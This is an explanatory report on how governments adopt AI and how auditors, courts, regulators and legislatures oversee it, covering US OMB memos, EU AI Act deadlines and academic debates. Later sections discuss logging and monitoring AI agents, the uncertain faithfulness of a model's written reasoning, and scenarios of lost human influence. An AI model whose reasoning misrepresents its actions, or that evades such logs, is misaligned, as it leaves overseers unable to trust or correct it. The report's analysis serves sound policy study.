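# Government Adoption of AI and the Development of Oversight Institutions

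## How governments acquire AI and who checks its use

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as summarising documents, reading medical scans, assessing travellers and looking for fraud in benefit claims. Adoption means taking AI into government work, from the first trial to routine use. Oversight means checking that use, and an oversight body is an institution with authority to examine, question or stop it. Some oversight bodies are part of the agency that runs the AI. Others, such as courts and national auditors, predate computers, and their staff have had to work out how their existing powers over ledgers and case files apply to software.

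People discussing "government AI" often confuse what AI models can do with what a government can do with them. What the models can do depends mainly on the companies that train them. Government AI capability is what a government can do in practice with the models, data, computing power and staff it has. A ministry may hold a licence for the best model on the market and get little from it because its records are disorganised or nobody there can test the output. Staff with AI skills are scarce in the United States government. Just under 3% of the roughly 56,000 technical jobs that the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

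Most governments measure AI adoption by counting use cases, each of which is one application of AI to one task. They publish the count in an inventory (or register), a list of the AI systems they use or plan to use. Plans can make up a large share of the list. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by the US government's independent auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the inventories of 11 agencies. They listed 282 use cases for generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images), but 159 of these were not yet in operational use because they were still proposals, purchases in progress or systems under development.

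The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found in its *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) that 35 of the 36 members it surveyed used AI somewhere in government, and 11 audited systems after deployment. The oversight lag is the time between a use of AI becoming common and an institution being able to check it.

### Four routes into an agency

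An agency can build a system with its own staff. It then holds the code, data and test results, so an auditor only has to ask the agency for them. An in-house system can use an existing model. Some governments take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and run it on their own machines. The OECD suggests that they do this to control their data and depend less on a single vendor.

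Buying under contract is more common, at least in the US federal government. Most use cases in the 2025 federal inventories lack information about who developed them. Among the roughly 1,600 that include it, Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing about 63%, and 72% of those that had been deployed. A purchased model comes with the vendor's usage policy, which limits what customers may do with it. Buying can also lead to vendor lock-in, where a customer depends on one supplier because switching would cost too much. Both cause disputes over who sets the direction of government AI.

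Vendors also add AI to software that an agency already has. An update might let a word processor draft letters, for example. Because the agency signs no new contract, it doesn't ask the questions that a purchase prompts. The federal rules now in force come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21. The memo carries over a statutory definition of an AI system that leaves out "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". The law firm Covington (2025) likewise reads the policy as aimed at software that agencies use mainly for its AI. The exclusion clearly covers a writing assistant in a word processor. It is less clear whether it covers a risk score that a vendor adds to a case-management system, since such a system is hardly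 a common product.

Staff also bring AI into government themselves, for instance by pasting a citizen's letter into a public chatbot. This use leaves no purchase record and is unlikely to appear in an inventory. Most oversight of it comes from agency policies on acceptable use of generative AI, which OMB gave agencies 270 days to write.

### Who can look and who can stop

| Overseer | What it can obtain | Can it stop a system? |
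|---|---|---|
| Agency AI officer and risk reviewers | Test results, risk documents, a list of the agency's sensitive uses | Yes, if the agency's leaders back them |
| Inspector general (a US official who audits and investigates one agency from inside it, with legal protections for independence) | The agency's records and staff | No; recommends changes and can refer crimes to prosecutors |
| Audit office | Records from across government | No; recommends and reports to the legislature |
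| Legislature | Testimony, documents, regular reports | Yes, by passing a law or withholding money |
| Courts | Evidence in a case that someone brings | Yes, where the use breaks a law; more often a judge reverses one decision |
| Data-protection or AI regulator | Documentation and access to systems | Often, in Europe; the US has no general federal equivalent |
| The public and the press | Inventories, public-records requests, a person's own file | No; they can complain, appeal or sue |

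In the United States, the officials who can shut off an AI model the same day work for the agency that wanted it. Auditors are more independent, but they can only make recommendations. Courts and Congress are independent and can compel an agency to comply, but a court can't act until someone sues, and Congress needs a majority to pass a law.

Each US agency has a chief AI officer, whose duties under M-25-21 can conflict because they include both promoting AI and overseeing compliance with the risk rules. In an April 2025 fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk (2025), the White House called on these officials "to serve as change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy." An advocate can still be a careful reviewer, but the fact sheet strongly suggests that the White House valued promotion more than oversight.

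Auditors are limited in a different way, because much of their work starts with a request. GAO did its generative AI review because Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey asked for it. The work ran from June 2024 to July 2025, and over roughly the same period the White House replaced the rules agencies had been following.

### The American rules

Congress and two presidents built those rules in stages. In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which gave agencies nine principles for trustworthy AI and told them to inventory their unclassified, non-sensitive uses of it. The AI in Government Act, from the same month, instructed OMB to write guidance. OMB had still not done so two years later, when Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. That law also required agencies to keep the inventories, share them with one another and publish them,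 so a president could no longer end the requirement alone.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed in October 2023, and OMB issued memo M-24-10 in March 2024. Under M-24-10, each agency had to name a chief AI officer and adopt minimum safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. If a system lacked the safeguards on 1 December 2024, the agency had to stop using it until the safeguards were in place. A second memo, M-24-18, covered purchasing. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and on 3 April OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and M-24-18 with M-25-22.

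The new memo on agency use of AI kept most of the Biden memo's requirements. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the two and found the same definition of AI, the same officers and inventories, and largely the same minimum practices. Agencies must still stop using systems that fall short. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo while working at the White House, so she has some stake in its survival, but MeriTalk and Brookings also described the new memo as close to the old one.

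The cuts removed protections for individuals. Agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision or offer a way to opt out of such decisions. They also no longer have an explicit duty to look for AI-enabled discrimination, although they must still watch for breaches of civil rights law. OMB merged the two sensitive categories into one, high-impact AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The list of uses that OMB presumes to be sensitive no longer includes election systems or educational uses such as cheating detection and admissions.

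Neither administration's memo covered all government uses of AI. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its risk practices. The Defense Department does not have to inventory individual use cases.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop, a trade news site, asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Six had met the requirements, including NASA and the departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. Others had reclassified use cases or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* listed Homeland Security and Justice, which run much of the government's law enforcement AI, among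 the agencies that were behind.

### A fraud-check model, from purchase to appeal

Suppose a federal benefits agency buys a model that gives each new claim a fraud score, and investigators review the highest-scoring claims before the agency pays them. The rules discussed in this hypothetical example are currently in force.

The programme office describes what it wants and a contracting officer chooses a vendor. Friedler and Selbst note that M-25-22 requires the contract for a high-impact use to ensure compliance with the minimum practices. At this stage the agency head can drop the project and the contracting officer can decline to sign. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, and the protest normally freezes the contract until GAO decides, but it will concern the competition, not the people whose claims the model will score.

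Next, an official has to decide whether the system is high-impact. OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for what the agency does. An official could argue that a system does not meet this condition because investigators make the decisions and use the score only to choose which file to open. Having a human in the process does not by itself take a system out of the category, and the chief AI officer can overrule the official at any time. If the official decides that the system is not high-impact and is not overruled, the special safeguards for high-impact AI do not apply.

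Agencies do make this argument. Brookings matched use cases across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their sensitive label, while 175 had kept it. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision. M-24-10 had already used that phrase, but the 2024 reporting rules also covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, a lower standard that a fraud score would easily meet.

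If the agency accepts the label, it must test the model before deployment. If the vendor will not share the code, the agency can run sample claims through the model and study the results. The agency must also complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the model's likely effects and safeguards, which must cover its purpose, data, costs and possible harm to privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from elsewhere in the agency who took no part in the development then records any concerns. The reviewer has no veto, but the comments go to the official who decides whether to sign and accept the risk.

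An agency can avoid these steps in two ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, on the ground that meeting it would raise the overall risk or badly impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Alternatively, the officer can certify the project as a pilot of limited scale and duration, which must follow the minimum practices only where practicable. People in a pilot should be able to opt out "when possible", though an agency looking for fraud will probably decide that opting out isn't possible.

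Once the model is in use, the agency has to monitor it and shut it down if it falls out of compliance. The programme's managers or the AI officer can shut it down immediately. The inspector general or GAO can investigate, but they publish their findings months later.

Suppose the model flags a woman who changed her address and her bank in the same month. An investigator reviews her file and can clear it. This is human oversight, the requirement that a person review an AI output and be able to override it. If the investigator agrees with the score, the payment stops and she receives a letter, which M-25-21 does not require to mention a model. She can ask for a human review and appeal "when appropriate", and the agency may use its ordinary appeals process for this. An appeals officer who believes her can restore the payment, but the model stays in use for everyone else.

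As a last resort, she can sue in federal court. A judge can reverse the decision and, if the programme itself is unlawful, bar the agency from using the model. She would have to base her case on the benefits statute, the Constitution or general administrative law, because OMB states that its memo creates no rights for the public. Congress could also end the programme by cutting off its funding, but someone would first have to tell lawmakers about the problem.

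### The European rules and their dates

A benefits agency in the European Union would be subject to a law enforced by outside regulators. The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists access to essential public services, law enforcement, migration and justice among the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. A fraud score that leads officials to refuse or reclaim benefits would probably count. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss (2026), reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

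A public authority that uses high-risk AI must follow the supplier's instructions, assign human oversight to competent people and keep the system's logs. For most Annex III uses, it must also register the use in an EU database and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them, a kind of notice that Washington dropped. Before first use, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights and send the result to the regulator. Article 27, as amended in 2026 and reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reduces this work by letting an authority reuse parts of a data-protection assessment it has already done.

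National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties and can order a system off the market. In Spain, a dedicated AI supervision agency does this. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation, and since the amendments they request it through the market surveillance authority. Each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies.

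The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The dates that now concern public authorities are these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; a duty to train staff about AI, which the 2026 amendments softened |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine |
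| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Final date for AI in the EU's own large IT systems, if in use before 2 August 2027 |

The last row comes from the consolidated text in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI. That article was not postponed, but the rules that define "high-risk" were, so a claimant probably could not use the right before December 2027.

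Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the Act. Agencies could keep adopting AI in the meantime. A system already on the market before the new start date stays outside these rules until its design changes significantly or, if it is intended for public authorities, until August 2030. The European Union applies this grace period to a type and model of system, based on when the first unit was sold. An agency that buys its fraud model in 2028 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply, if the vendor had sold the same design somewhere in the Union before December 2027.

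## Arguments about whether policy steers adoption and whether oversight follows

European agencies can keep buying AI while lawmakers postpone the rules for it. Some writers expect adoption to usually come before rules, because industry and rivalry between states push AI into government faster than anyone can legislate. Others think governments are slow adopters whose own hiring and purchasing determine how much AI they use. Writers also disagree about whether oversight encourages or slows adoption, and about whether adoption strengthens or weakens the institutions that check the state.

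### Supply, rivalry and the pacing problem

On one view, governments have little control over how much AI they use, because companies build the models and sell them widely, and the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) reports that the computing power a language model needs to reach a fixed standard has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, the same performance takes an eighth of the computing power after two years, so a ministry that finds automation too expensive today may be able to afford it in 2028.

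Vendors also lower the barriers to adoption by adding AI to existing software, as Lewis (2026) notes in *AI in government*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a US think tank.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition also pushes states towards AI, because a state that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation could lose ground to one that gives more of this work to AI. Administrators have their own reasons to switch, since software can run around the clock and may cost less than staff in the long run. If this is right, policy mostly changes when a government adopts AI and what for. For example, if a legislature bans facial recognition, the police may still use AI to search video for a car or a red coat, and the ban may last only until neighbouring forces report good results.

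People who hold this view often add that law changes more slowly than technology, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes as saying that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Adam Thierer argued in The Bridge (2018) that the problem forces governments to rethink how they regulate many sectors.

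Acting early does not solve the problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains why with the Collingridge dilemma, which dates from 1980. Early in a technology's life, lawmakers can still change its course but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and changing it is expensive. An agency buying a fraud-scoring model faces the same dilemma on a smaller scale. Before it signs the contract, it can still decline the purchase, but nobody knows how many honest claimants the model will flag. Five years later the agency knows, but the staff who used to check claims by hand have left.

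Critics of the pacing problem say it exaggerates how much new law a new technology needs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends old, general laws that apply to everyone, whatever tools they use. It argues that legislators who feel they must "do something" about each new abuse end up banning conduct that is already illegal. The claimant in the fraud-check example needs no AI statute to sue. General drafting has limits, though. In the article's example, the 1976 US Copyright Act used technology-neutral language, but home video recorders and streaming still caused disputes that its drafters had not foreseen.

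Courts and legislatures continually update the law by interpreting and amending it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) emphasizes this flexibility but acknowledges that legal responses often come after harm has occurred.

Another criticism, made in *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem*, is that worry about the pacing problem comes partly from technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path and society has to adapt. Determinism looks especially doubtful when the user is the government, which can give its own agencies orders. The Trump administration replaced both OMB memos in only about ten weeks. But OMB took years to write the guidance that Congress had ordered in 2020, and slow lawmaking can't explain that delay.

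Another objection to the supply argument is that access to a good model is only one part of government AI capability. A cheaper model would not have helped much in either of the following cases. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a machine-learning model that correctly identified bogus firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags. Lewis gives a hypothetical case in which the US Office of Personnel Management uses AI to read scanned retirement files, but staff still have to fetch the paper records from underground storage in Boyers, Pennsylvania.

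If supply determines how much governments adopt AI, those that can buy the same models should reach similar levels of use within a few years, even if their policies are very different. A strict rule should delay adoption or shift it to other tasks, and adoption should catch up quickly once the rule is repealed. Large, persistent gaps between governments with the same access would count against the argument.

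### How much a lag costs

Some simple arithmetic shows how serious the pacing problem could be. Suppose the number of AI uses grows by a fraction g each year, and oversight bodies have the staff and budget for the number of uses that existed d years ago. The share of present uses that they can cover is then:

coverage = (1 + g)^(−d)

If uses double every year, g is 1. With a two-year lag, coverage is 1/(2 × 2), or 25%. A government with 400 uses has enough reviewers for the 100 it had two years earlier. Other growth rates and lags give these results:

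| Yearly growth in uses | Six-month lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag | Four-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 50% | 82% | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 100% (doubling) | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 200% (tripling) | 58% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Faster growth reduces coverage by a much larger proportion when the lag is long. Going from 50% growth to tripling cuts coverage from 82% to 58% with a six-month lag, and from 20% to almost nothing with a four-year lag.

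As long as the number of uses doubles every year, each extra year of lag halves coverage. An extra lag of 16 months, the length of the European Union's postponement for Annex III uses, would cut coverage to about 40 percent of what it would otherwise be.

Coverage stays at 25% as long as growth and lag stay the same, but the number of unchecked uses rises from 75 to 150 to 300. If growth stopped, oversight would catch up in two years. The gap is permanent only if adoption never levels off, and adoption will presumably level off at some point.

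More productive auditors also raise coverage. If new tools let each auditor check p times as many uses as the legislature expected when it set the budget, coverage becomes p(1 + g)^(−d), up to a maximum of 100%. Doubling each auditor's output raises coverage from 25% to 50%, as much as cutting a year from the lag. But if the legislature notices and starts budgeting for half as many auditors per use, coverage returns to 25% two years later.

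Auditors' productivity therefore has to keep rising. If it grows by a fraction h each year, the number of uses grows by a fraction g and the lag is d years, auditors cover a share ((1 + h)/(1 + g))^d of uses. If uses double each year, the lag is two years and productivity grows by 50% a year, they cover 56%. They cover everything only if their productivity grows as fast as the number of uses.

The model could overstate the problem because it counts a tool that summarises meetings the same as one that scores a million benefit claims. With 25% coverage, auditors who start with the most dangerous systems could check nearly all of them. One court ruling or ban can also deal with hundreds of uses at once, so oversight doesn't have to grow in proportion to adoption. But the model could also understate the problem, because coverage doesn't measure how thorough a check is or what the checker can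 do about a bad result. It also assumes that oversight was once adequate, which is optimistic.

It also treats growth and lag as fixed, but a government's hiring and its oversight may both affect how fast its AI use grows.

### Talent, money and purchasing

*The AI Adoption Gap*, a 2025 essay by Vaintrob for the research group Forethought, argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector even though it can buy much the same technology. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs grew from 0.5% to 2% of private-sector job postings, while the public-sector share stayed at around 0.25%. In a late-2024 survey by Amazon Web Services, 12% of 839 public-sector IT decision-makers said their organisation had adopted generative AI. Another survey found that over 28% of US adults used it for work, but it measured use by individuals rather than organisations, so the comparison is rough.

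Vaintrob attributes slow government adoption of AI to a shortage of technical staff, too little money, convoluted purchasing, old computer systems and undigitised records. Posted salaries for AI jobs are about 50% higher in the private sector. Officials also have little incentive to try new tools, because they are blamed if a tool fails and get little reward if it saves money. Lewis adds that budget rules often prevent agencies from keeping what they save, and that spending deadlines push them to spend a large project's whole budget regardless of what it actually costs.

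On this account, policy matters a lot, though the policies that matter are mostly mundane ones about pay, purchasing and data. No single policy sets the rate of adoption across the federal government.

Vaintrob also thinks delay is dangerous. If companies and lobbyists use advanced AI and regulators don't, the regulators may be unable to follow what the companies are doing. Pressure to automate keeps building until a crisis or a sudden change of priorities makes agencies adopt AI in a hurry, with less testing and few staff who understand the systems. By then the models are more capable, so a mistake can do more harm. There may also be fewer suppliers, which would leave the government with less bargaining power. Agencies that adopt AI early and gradually can learn on easier problems.

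*Governing with AI*, a 2026 policy brief by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, makes a milder version of the case. It says that waiting until every risk is gone would widen the gap with the private sector and further damage public confidence in government.

Early adoption also has drawbacks. Lewis recalls that agencies made uneven choices in the first big wave of cloud computing, and vendor lock-in still limits many of them. An agency that waits can buy a cheaper product that others have tested. Vaintrob concedes that even steady adoption could backfire if it makes decision-makers complacent about the risks, or makes them want more automation than the government can safely handle. So the case for starting early depends on agencies using the time to build expertise, and buying a chatbot licence doesn't guarantee that they will.

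To handle a late rush, she suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts outside government who could join agencies in a crisis. But the agencies would still have to approve the tools, buy them and train people, and those steps are much of the reason agencies are slow now.

A shortage of talent may limit adoption less than the essay suggests. The use cases disclosed by US civilian agencies more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and nearly every government in the OECD's survey already uses AI somewhere. An agency without AI engineers can hire a contractor, but it will then struggle to judge the contractor's work. Régis and colleagues warn that expertise is becoming concentrated in vendors, and that governments often lack the documentation and audit trails they need to evaluate systems that affect people's rights. A shortage of skilled staff may therefore harm oversight more than adoption.

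If adoption depends on capacity, agencies with the same rules and vendors should adopt AI differently according to their staff and purchasing. Agencies with more technical staff should put more of their planned uses into operation, and an agency that loses technical staff should slow down. The warning about crises can also be checked. If it is right, agencies with little AI experience should skip more tests in an emergency than agencies that have used AI for years.

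### Whether oversight speeds adoption or slows it

Régis and colleagues argue that oversight sustains adoption by maintaining trust. They propose a "Trust Stack" of measures for public-sector AI. Governments would publish registers and impact assessments, and label services that use AI. People could challenge a decision and get a remedy. Bodies that include academics, unions and civil society groups would monitor the systems continuously, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

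The argument is more convincing about officials' trust than about the public's. Civil servants tend to avoid risk, and when they aren't sure they may use a tool, many will leave it alone and others will use it without saying so. A clear rule protects both groups from blame. Vaintrob makes this point and reports some support for it. Reviewers of the AI compliance plans that US agencies had published by October 2024 found "regulatory ambiguity" among the five common barriers.

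Citizens rarely get to choose whether an agency uses a model to process their claim, so their distrust doesn't directly reduce adoption. Many don't know the model exists. Régis and colleagues report that two-thirds of people in South Africa have never heard of AI or have little or no understanding of it. Public trust matters mostly when a failure becomes political, as when South Korea rolled back AI textbooks over factual errors and privacy risks.

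Other writers think oversight mainly gets in the way. Lewis puts "excessive risk management" first in a list of the structures and habits that keep government from benefiting from AI, ahead of rigid hierarchies and organisational silos. If several offices must approve each step of a fraud check, a faster model saves little time. The White House took a similar view in 2025 when it told chief AI officers to advocate for AI. Even Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a July 2026 article that calls for much stronger oversight, acknowledges in a footnote that some of its proposals may slow adoption. It treats this as a serious drawback because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

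These writers are often discussing different rules. A page listing the tools that staff may use takes a few minutes to read and removes doubt about what is allowed, while an impact assessment takes staff time on every project. Some use cases lost their sensitive label between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that agencies find the heavier duties burdensome, though some of those uses may never have deserved the label.

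A safeguard can also slow adoption without making anyone safer. Vaintrob warns that agencies will drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when they need them most, and that poorly designed ones can give a false appearance of safety. In other cases oversight should slow adoption, as when a reviewer stops a fraud-detection model that accuses honest people.

Comparing countries will not easily show whether oversight helps or slows AI adoption, because well-run governments tend to have both strong auditors and plenty of AI. A better test would compare adoption before and after a rule takes effect, especially if the rule covers some agencies and leaves out similar ones. If clear rules help, routine uses should grow faster in the covered agencies once the guidance is out. If oversight mostly slows adoption, covered uses should stall, or agencies should relabel them, while exempt uses keep growing.

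### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson theorize that a strong state and strong checks on it develop together. They argue in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor* that liberty survives only where the state and society are both powerful and roughly balanced, because a state that is too weak can't protect people's rights and one that is too strong violates them. According to MIT News, they call the joint growth of state and society the "Red Queen effect", after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass* in which Alice has to keep running to stay in the same place.

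Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive*, turn the idea into a formal model with two players. The elite that controls the state invests in state capacity, such as the ability to raise taxes and enforce laws, while society invests in its ability to organise. Both investments make the country more productive. The two sides also compete for power, and the winner sets policy. Greater capacity improves a side's chances of winning but does not guarantee it.

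Capacity costs more to build below a certain threshold than above it. A tax office, for example, has to train and station its inspectors before it collects much. A small early advantage can therefore grow into a large one, and countries that start out alike can end up with three different kinds of state. If the elite pulls ahead, the state becomes despotic, as in Prussia. If society dominates, the state stays weak, as in Montenegro. If they begin roughly level, each has to keep investing to hold off the other, and the state becomes "inclusive", as in Switzerland.

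The inclusive state ends up with more capacity than the despotic one, because a ruler without rivals has less reason to keep investing. The model also implies that the same shock strengthening the state may move a weak state into the corridor but push a balanced one out of it into despotism.

Bullock and colleagues treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks, as a shock of this kind. Their first worry is that it makes monitoring much easier. Police now look through camera footage after someone reports a crime, but an AI model could watch every feed continuously and catch every minor offence. The paper's example is a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. This is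 illegal, but police officers usually have the discretion to ignore it. That discretion disappeared once a regulator could see every case. Bullock and colleagues expect a similar loss of discretion inside agencies, where decisions would move from officials who meet the public to whoever designs the central system.

The paper also warns of the opposite failure, in which companies, criminals and ordinary citizens adopt AI faster than the government does. They could then build financial arrangements and false identities that officials can't untangle, and the state could lose control. The paper therefore recommends that governments adopt AI while society also grows stronger through privacy technology, human involvement in decisions and better tools for public consultation. In a summary of the paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock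 compares the task to walking a high wire.

In the lag model, the Red Queen effect would shorten the lag whenever government adoption of AI speeds up. More government AI would alarm people, who would organise, and legislators would then give auditors more money.

Critics doubt that citizens can keep up with a growing state. Catalyst's *Book Review* argues that Acemoglu and Robinson never properly define society and expect citizens to keep pace forever. The reviewer points to public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics. A citizen who spends her evenings studying a fraud model does all the work, while every claimant benefits, so most people will reasonably not bother. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the state keeps growing even inside the corridor.

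The theory is also hard to test because nobody has a good way to measure a country's position. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had AI models score the power of state and society in 12 countries decade by decade, then compared the scores with V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings. The two sets of scores mostly agreed on society's power, with rank correlations of 0.89 for China and 0.87 for France (1 is perfect agreement). The correlation for the United States was about −0.1, but the experts' rating of American civil society hardly changes over the period, so there was little variation to match. Decade-to-decade changes in the two sets of scores for state power were almost unrelated in most countries.

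Songhori attributes the failure to the V-Dem measure, which tracks control over territory and barely changes in established states. Even where the models' scores matched the expert ratings well, the match is weak evidence, because the models had probably seen those ratings in training. For now, the scores are a poor way to tell whether AI has pushed a country out of the corridor.

The theory is also difficult to apply to audit offices, because auditors work for the state and the pressure in the theory comes from organised citizens. A bigger audit office is evidence of the Red Queen effect only if outside pressure produced it. The theory's historical cases also unfold over generations, while a government could double its AI use several times before society reacts.

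If the theory applies, cheap AI should make countries diverge. In countries where courts, journalists and campaign groups were already strong, oversight should expand soon after adoption does, and government AI capability should eventually be highest there. Countries where they were weak should see adoption rise without more oversight. If oversight coverage falls by about the same amount in both kinds of country, the theory explains little about AI.

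### Officials who can refuse

The narrow corridor assumes that society keeps its strength while the state gains new tools. Forethought argues that AI could reduce that strength by replacing soldiers and civil servants, who are also citizens and some of whom refuse bad orders. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, some military commanders refused orders, which Forethought says probably prevented a greater catastrophe. An AI system that simply follows instructions would not refuse. The slowness of a large bureaucracy also limits how much a leader can impose on a country. AI could remove that limit, and it could make surveillance cheap enough for a government to prosecute its opponents on a scale that was previously impractical.

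The article is mainly about the military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement, where outsiders already see little. Much of the work is secret, and legislators often lack access or expertise. Contracts often forbid the AI company from keeping any data, so the company can't tell what its model is doing.

Using AI agents in a benefits office could also remove a human check. An investigator who thinks the fraud scores are unfair can clear files, work slowly or talk to a journalist. If an AI agent reviews the files, nobody is there to do this. The human check may already be weak, though. Régis and colleagues report that Spanish police using a system meant to combat gender-based violence followed the algorithm's risk score in 95% of cases.

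A good reply, made partly by Forethought, is that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and create records that other AI systems can search. When an official quietly delays acting on a file, there may be no record. Forethought's article proposes that agencies log their use of AI, keep the logs as federal records and send automatic warnings of suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees. It also supports "law-following AI", trained to obey the law as well as its instructions, though nobody has settled which laws it should follow or how it should judge a doubtful case.

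This depends on the logs being accurate and on someone outside the agency reading them. Bullock and colleagues note that researchers are still studying how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what it does. A president who controls the agency may also control access to its logs.

Officials who drag their feet can delay a lawful reform as easily as an unlawful order, and they can treat some claimants worse than others. Losing them would do real harm during a coup but might be an improvement in normal times.

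Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that states look after their citizens partly because of elections but also, and perhaps more, because they need people to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and run the offices and courts. They point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their people because they depend less on taxing them. If AI does most of the work and its profits supply most of the tax, ordinary democracies could also become less responsive to their citizens. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out. The researchers think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence.

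Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that the economy, the state and the wider culture check one another by arguing that influence between them can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Attempts to fix the problem can also backfire. If the state supports people who lose their jobs to AI, they come to depend on it just as it stops depending on their taxes. The incentive to replace people also applies everywhere at once, presumably including in courts and audit offices.

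The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. Norway was a working democracy before it found oil and still is. We would expect this from Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a shock's effect depends on how strong society was beforehand. A country with a robust parliament and press might keep both while taking in large AI revenues. But AI could also replace civil servants, which oil never did in Norway.

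If Forethought is right, agencies that replace staff with AI should see fewer refusals, internal objections and whistleblower complaints per decision, and courts should find more unlawful orders that nobody resisted. If AI is easier to audit, investigators should instead discover violations sooner than they did when people made the decisions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments should invest less in educating their citizens and give up less power to them as taxes on work shrink as a share of revenue, even in established democracies. Most governments still rely heavily on taxing their citizens, so evidence on this last prediction should arrive much later than evidence about refusals and complaints.

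## What comparisons between countries show

If the supply argument is right, rich countries should by now use AI to about the same extent. The fullest comparison is the survey behind the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, which covers 36 members. Germany and the United States did not take part.

According to a related OECD working paper (2026), the data came from senior digital-government officials, who answered for their central governments in the first half of 2025. Their answers covered January 2023 to December 2024. OECD staff checked the answers against supporting evidence and could amend them before each country approved its final version. The figures labelled 2025 therefore describe governments up to the end of 2024.

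Germany and the United States are missing from the data, but each country counts once, so their absence barely affects the percentages. For example, the share of countries with pre-deployment risk assessments is 39%, and including the two would put it between 37% and 42%. The bigger loss is that nobody can compare American agencies with those in other countries on the same questions.

### How far use has spread

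Between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, the share of countries using AI for internal processes, such as sorting documents, rose from 70% to 86%. The share using it in public services rose from 67% to 75%. The share using it in policymaking rose only slightly, from 33% to 36%.

Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland have data only for the later survey. Among the 33 countries with data for both surveys, internal use reached 85% and use in public services reached 76%, so the rise did not come from adding those three countries.

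Between the surveys, six countries started reporting AI in public services, while Mexico, Slovenia and Sweden stopped. Sweden is unlikely to have removed every AI tool from its public services in the two years when chatbots were spreading. More likely, a different official answered, or the same official read the question differently or couldn't document a "yes". The net gain was only three countries, so inconsistent answers could explain much of it. The gain in internal use is a little more reliable, since seven countries started reporting it and two stopped.

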